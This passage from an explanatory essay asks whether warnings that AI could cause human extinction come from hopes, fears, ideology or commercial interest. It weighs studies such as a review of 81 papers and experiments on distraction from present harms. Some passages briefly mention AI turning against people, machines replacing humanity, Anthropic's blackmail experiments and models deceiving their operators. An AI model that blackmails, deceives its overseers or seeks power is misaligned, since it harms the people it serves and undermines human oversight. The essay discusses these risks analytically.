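| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
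| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control connects the hopes in one column to the fears in the other. A machine that does all the work benefits the people who control it and threatens everyone else. Only the last fear is directly about killing, though stories in which a machine economy crowds people out also start from obsolescence. Cave and Dihal warn that these ideas "may be quite detached from the reality of the technology" but can still influence how people build and regulate it.

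In a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Dihal says that hope and fear come in pairs because the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to. She offers this as an explanation of what people imagine, but an explanation of a fear can also contain a good reason for it, and this one is close to an argument that the danger is real. An agent that can run a laboratory without supervision has the skill and the access to do something else there.

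Among people who believe superintelligence is coming, some expect paradise and others extinction. The National Catholic Reporter contrasts Geoffrey Hinton's warnings with "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that most diseases will be defeated and billions of people will escape poverty. Amodei, however, also sees a serious risk of disaster. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose work Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the despairing visions.

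Hopes and fears may lead many people to predict extreme outcomes, but there is a simpler explanation. Anyone who believes that a machine could out-think all of humanity should expect its effects to be enormous, and enormous effects could be very good or very bad. If that belief is wrong, both forecasts fail. The fact that the two forecasts appear together is a good reason to examine the belief they share, but it isn't evidence about whether that belief is true.

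Hopes also affect what people count as a disaster. Geraci writes that Moravec and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought it morally good for machines to take over from biological life. In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By that definition, suitable machines could replace every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction.

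Someone who longs for machines to replace people and someone who dreads it may agree completely about what will happen, but their feelings lead them to disagree about whether to prevent it. This is a practical worry because a developer who would be content with that outcome has less reason to take precautions.

### Ideology and money

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blame a group of movements they call the TESCREAL bundle. It includes transhumanism, which seeks to improve human beings through technology; effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; and longtermism. In its strong form, longtermism holds that so many people might live in the future that their interests can outweigh those of everyone alive now.

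*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes how such values enter a definition. In a 2002 essay, Nick Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably without much further technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. This is a fair criticism of the term "existential catastrophe", but it applies much less to extinction itself, because people of nearly every moral outlook would consider killing everyone a disaster.

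Some evidence also suggests that the two sides don't disagree mainly about values. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, it found 7,526 pairs of contradictory conclusions, and the disagreements came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The reasons guests gave in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them.

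The commercial explanation is that companies benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to end the world. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, suggests that talk of human-like general AI may come partly from business motives and partly from science fiction. Rehak also describes every existing system, including language models, as built for a specific kind of task. That description fits less well now that the same general models write software, prove theorems and control robots. Business motives may still explain some of the talk, but it is harder to argue that the talk has no basis in what the technology can do.

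Commercial interest can also lead people to deny a danger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that executives usually play risks down, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to profit from alarm would have little need for such agreements. An AI investor may gain from stories about AI's power but lose from the regulation those stories provoke, so the profit motive alone doesn't predict the investor's view.

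### A review of 81 papers

The most systematic support for the claim comes from *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's (2026) review of academic papers on AI and existential risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large research databases, for work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and cut the remaining 188 to 110 by screening titles and abstracts. They then read those 110 papers and dropped 29, leaving 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

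Bareis and colleagues first asked how the 81 papers define AI. Many compare it with people, often through games and other tests. A considerable proportion link the danger to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and according to one, AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Writers also switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches or exceeds people in every area, without explaining how anyone would recognise it. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the term stands for a mindset more than a theory.

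The criticism is sound where a paper simply assumes that machines will become conscious. But the better arguments for extinction, such as the paperclip maximiser, depend on a machine's skill at planning and don't require it to be conscious.

The reviewers also looked at forecasts and found that probability calculations were "very widespread". One author put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5% and assumed that it would immediately threaten humanity's existence. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make guesses seem objective and make their authors look like experts. Readers also come under pressure, since it seems irresponsible to refuse a measure that supposedly cuts the risk by a stated percentage. Precise numbers can also reassure people. Another paper in the review speculated that agents based on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about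 0.05%, a figure that is no easier to check than the 5% estimate.

The reviewers' third and most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers discuss what AI depends on in the real world, such as chips, data centres, investment, ownership and politics. David Thorstad is one exception, as he considers the physical limits on shrinking computer chips. Another author compares runaway AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit. An argument for extinction must address these matters because, as RAND stressed in its study, the AI would need control of physical systems.

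Bareis and colleagues conclude from this that these futures are "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the ones people face. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. If a paper never mentions electricity, its argument is incomplete, but the omission doesn't show that a lack of electricity would stop the AI. They also give no counts for their main findings, so readers can't tell whether the papers about sentient machines make up a tenth of the total or half.

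The reviewers included only peer-reviewed work in English, expecting peer review to select for careful argument. But they acknowledge that most of the debate happens in books, blog posts and technical reports. Their search would also have missed technical research on how training goes wrong unless it used one of their alarming search phrases. They also admit that critics of the extinction story seem to publish elsewhere, so the review may underrate both sides.

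The search date excludes nearly all the recent evidence, including Anthropic's blackmail experiments, *AI 2027*, the RAND study and the incidents of 2026. *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about institutions, and the RAND study is almost entirely about physical means. The complaint that nobody considers institutions or physical means was reasonable for the 81 papers, but it was out of date as a description of the whole debate by the time the review appeared in January 2026.

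The review also treats people with opposite views as allies, which weakens an explanation based on their interests. It names the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose political ties helped bring "the AI X-risk agenda" into the centre of American policy. Andreessen has publicly rejected the idea that AI will kill everyone and wants companies to build it faster.

### Frightened people can be right

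The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. A man who is terrified of flying would be afraid on any plane, but the engine on this one may still have failed. Thelot commits this fallacy in the essay by concluding that AI warnings matter less for policy because they resemble old prophecies.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis's essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, is an even clearer case. Lewis writes of people worried about AI that "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". He then attributes their fear to memories of nuclear weapons, a loss of confidence in democracy and competition for attention. All of this may be true of many of them, but it becomes relevant only once he has shown that they are wrong.

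His evidence for that is a list of predicted disasters that never came, such as world famine in the 1960s. A poor record of forecasting is a legitimate reason for doubt, but one of his examples is weak. He compares a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with the 7 million people killed by Covid-19, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years, so the warning was not far off. Thelot similarly mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. Such a list would contain only failures however high the risk had been, because nobody would have survived a correct prediction to record it.

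The origin of a belief does matter when someone asks others to take it on trust. How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the speaker was to give it anyway:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. An executive who profits from attention might give the warning 50% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. That warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 6%. A researcher who would lose a career by speaking out might do so 20% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, since honest people make mistakes. That warning should raise the estimate to nearly 10%. These figures are invented, but they show that a selfish motive weakens testimony without turning it into evidence against the danger.

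None of this applies to an argument or experiment that listeners can examine themselves. The case for instrumental convergence has the same strengths and gaps whatever Bostrom hoped or feared when he wrote it.

Psychological explanations work just as well against sceptics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that people fail to engage with warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Someone could use that list to dismiss every doubter, including those with excellent reasons. Financial interest is likewise as much a reason to suspect the reassurances of people who own shares in AI companies as the warnings of people who raise money for AI safety.

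Critics who want more attention for present harms have a particular reason to avoid this style of argument, because Lewis's essay uses it against them too. He calls many of the norms for responsible AI unnecessary and treats the fear of unemployment as one more groundless panic in a line going back to the Luddites.

### Telling a motive from a reason

Some people have made personal sacrifices to warn of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues write that Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticise the company freely, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Such sacrifices suggest sincerity, though a dramatic resignation can also bring fame.

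A better test is whether people change their minds when the evidence changes. Believers in a prophecy often explain away its failure, but the *AI 2027* team has moved its dates in both directions and published its reasons. The team seems to respond to evidence, at least about the speed of AI progress, though the dates have been much easier to test than the story's ending.

Researchers could also compare people who have seen the same evidence but differ in background or financial interests. If Geraci's religious explanation accounts for most of the fear, AI researchers who grew up in Japan should worry less than equally informed colleagues from the United States. If money accounts for it, people should worry less after they leave the industry and sell their shares. Hinton remained concerned after he left, but that is only one case.

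The 2022 forecasting tournament came close to such a comparison. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, so something other than the evidence they shared kept their estimates apart. This is probably the best support for the view that people's prior outlook shapes their estimates. It applies equally to both groups, and it doesn't show whether that outlook consists of hopes and fears or of different experience with earlier technologies.

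Hopes and fears can shape these stories most where evidence is scarce. The record of what Mythos 5 did on the internet is the same whoever reads it, although fear might still influence which experiments researchers design. But Christiano and Soares had almost no evidence to use when they argued about whether a superintelligence would spare anyone. Their temperaments may well have influenced their answers, though neither could show this about the other.

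### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

A warning could be sincere and even correct and still do damage by drawing attention away from other problems. Gebru has called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk encourages an arms race between nations and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Such critics want more attention for the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and invasions of privacy.

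Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps and find most of them poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Politicians also kept working on present problems. In 2024, the governor of California signed several bills on matters such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues still grant that there may be some distraction. For instance, removing biased material from training data helps reduce discrimination but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

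One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the examples, and the facts about California are easy to check. The examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but they cannot show how much more those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on public opinion with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read headlines that warned of an AI catastrophe, described present harms or stressed the benefits of AI, and then answered questions about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.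 Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion should not be "either-or".

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which one fear pushes another out of people's minds. But parliaments and research funders have limited time and money, so extinction could still displace bias on their agendas, even though people can easily worry about both. A committee that spends its only hearing on superintelligence, for example, has no time left for bias. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. To test for distraction inside institutions, researchers would need to compare how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

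Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that they have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this before Coxon's post, which showed that such warnings can at least attract attention.

The two causes compete less when one measure serves both. If a law requires independent experts to test a model before release, they can check it for discrimination and for a tendency to deceive its operators, though they would still have to decide how much time to give each.
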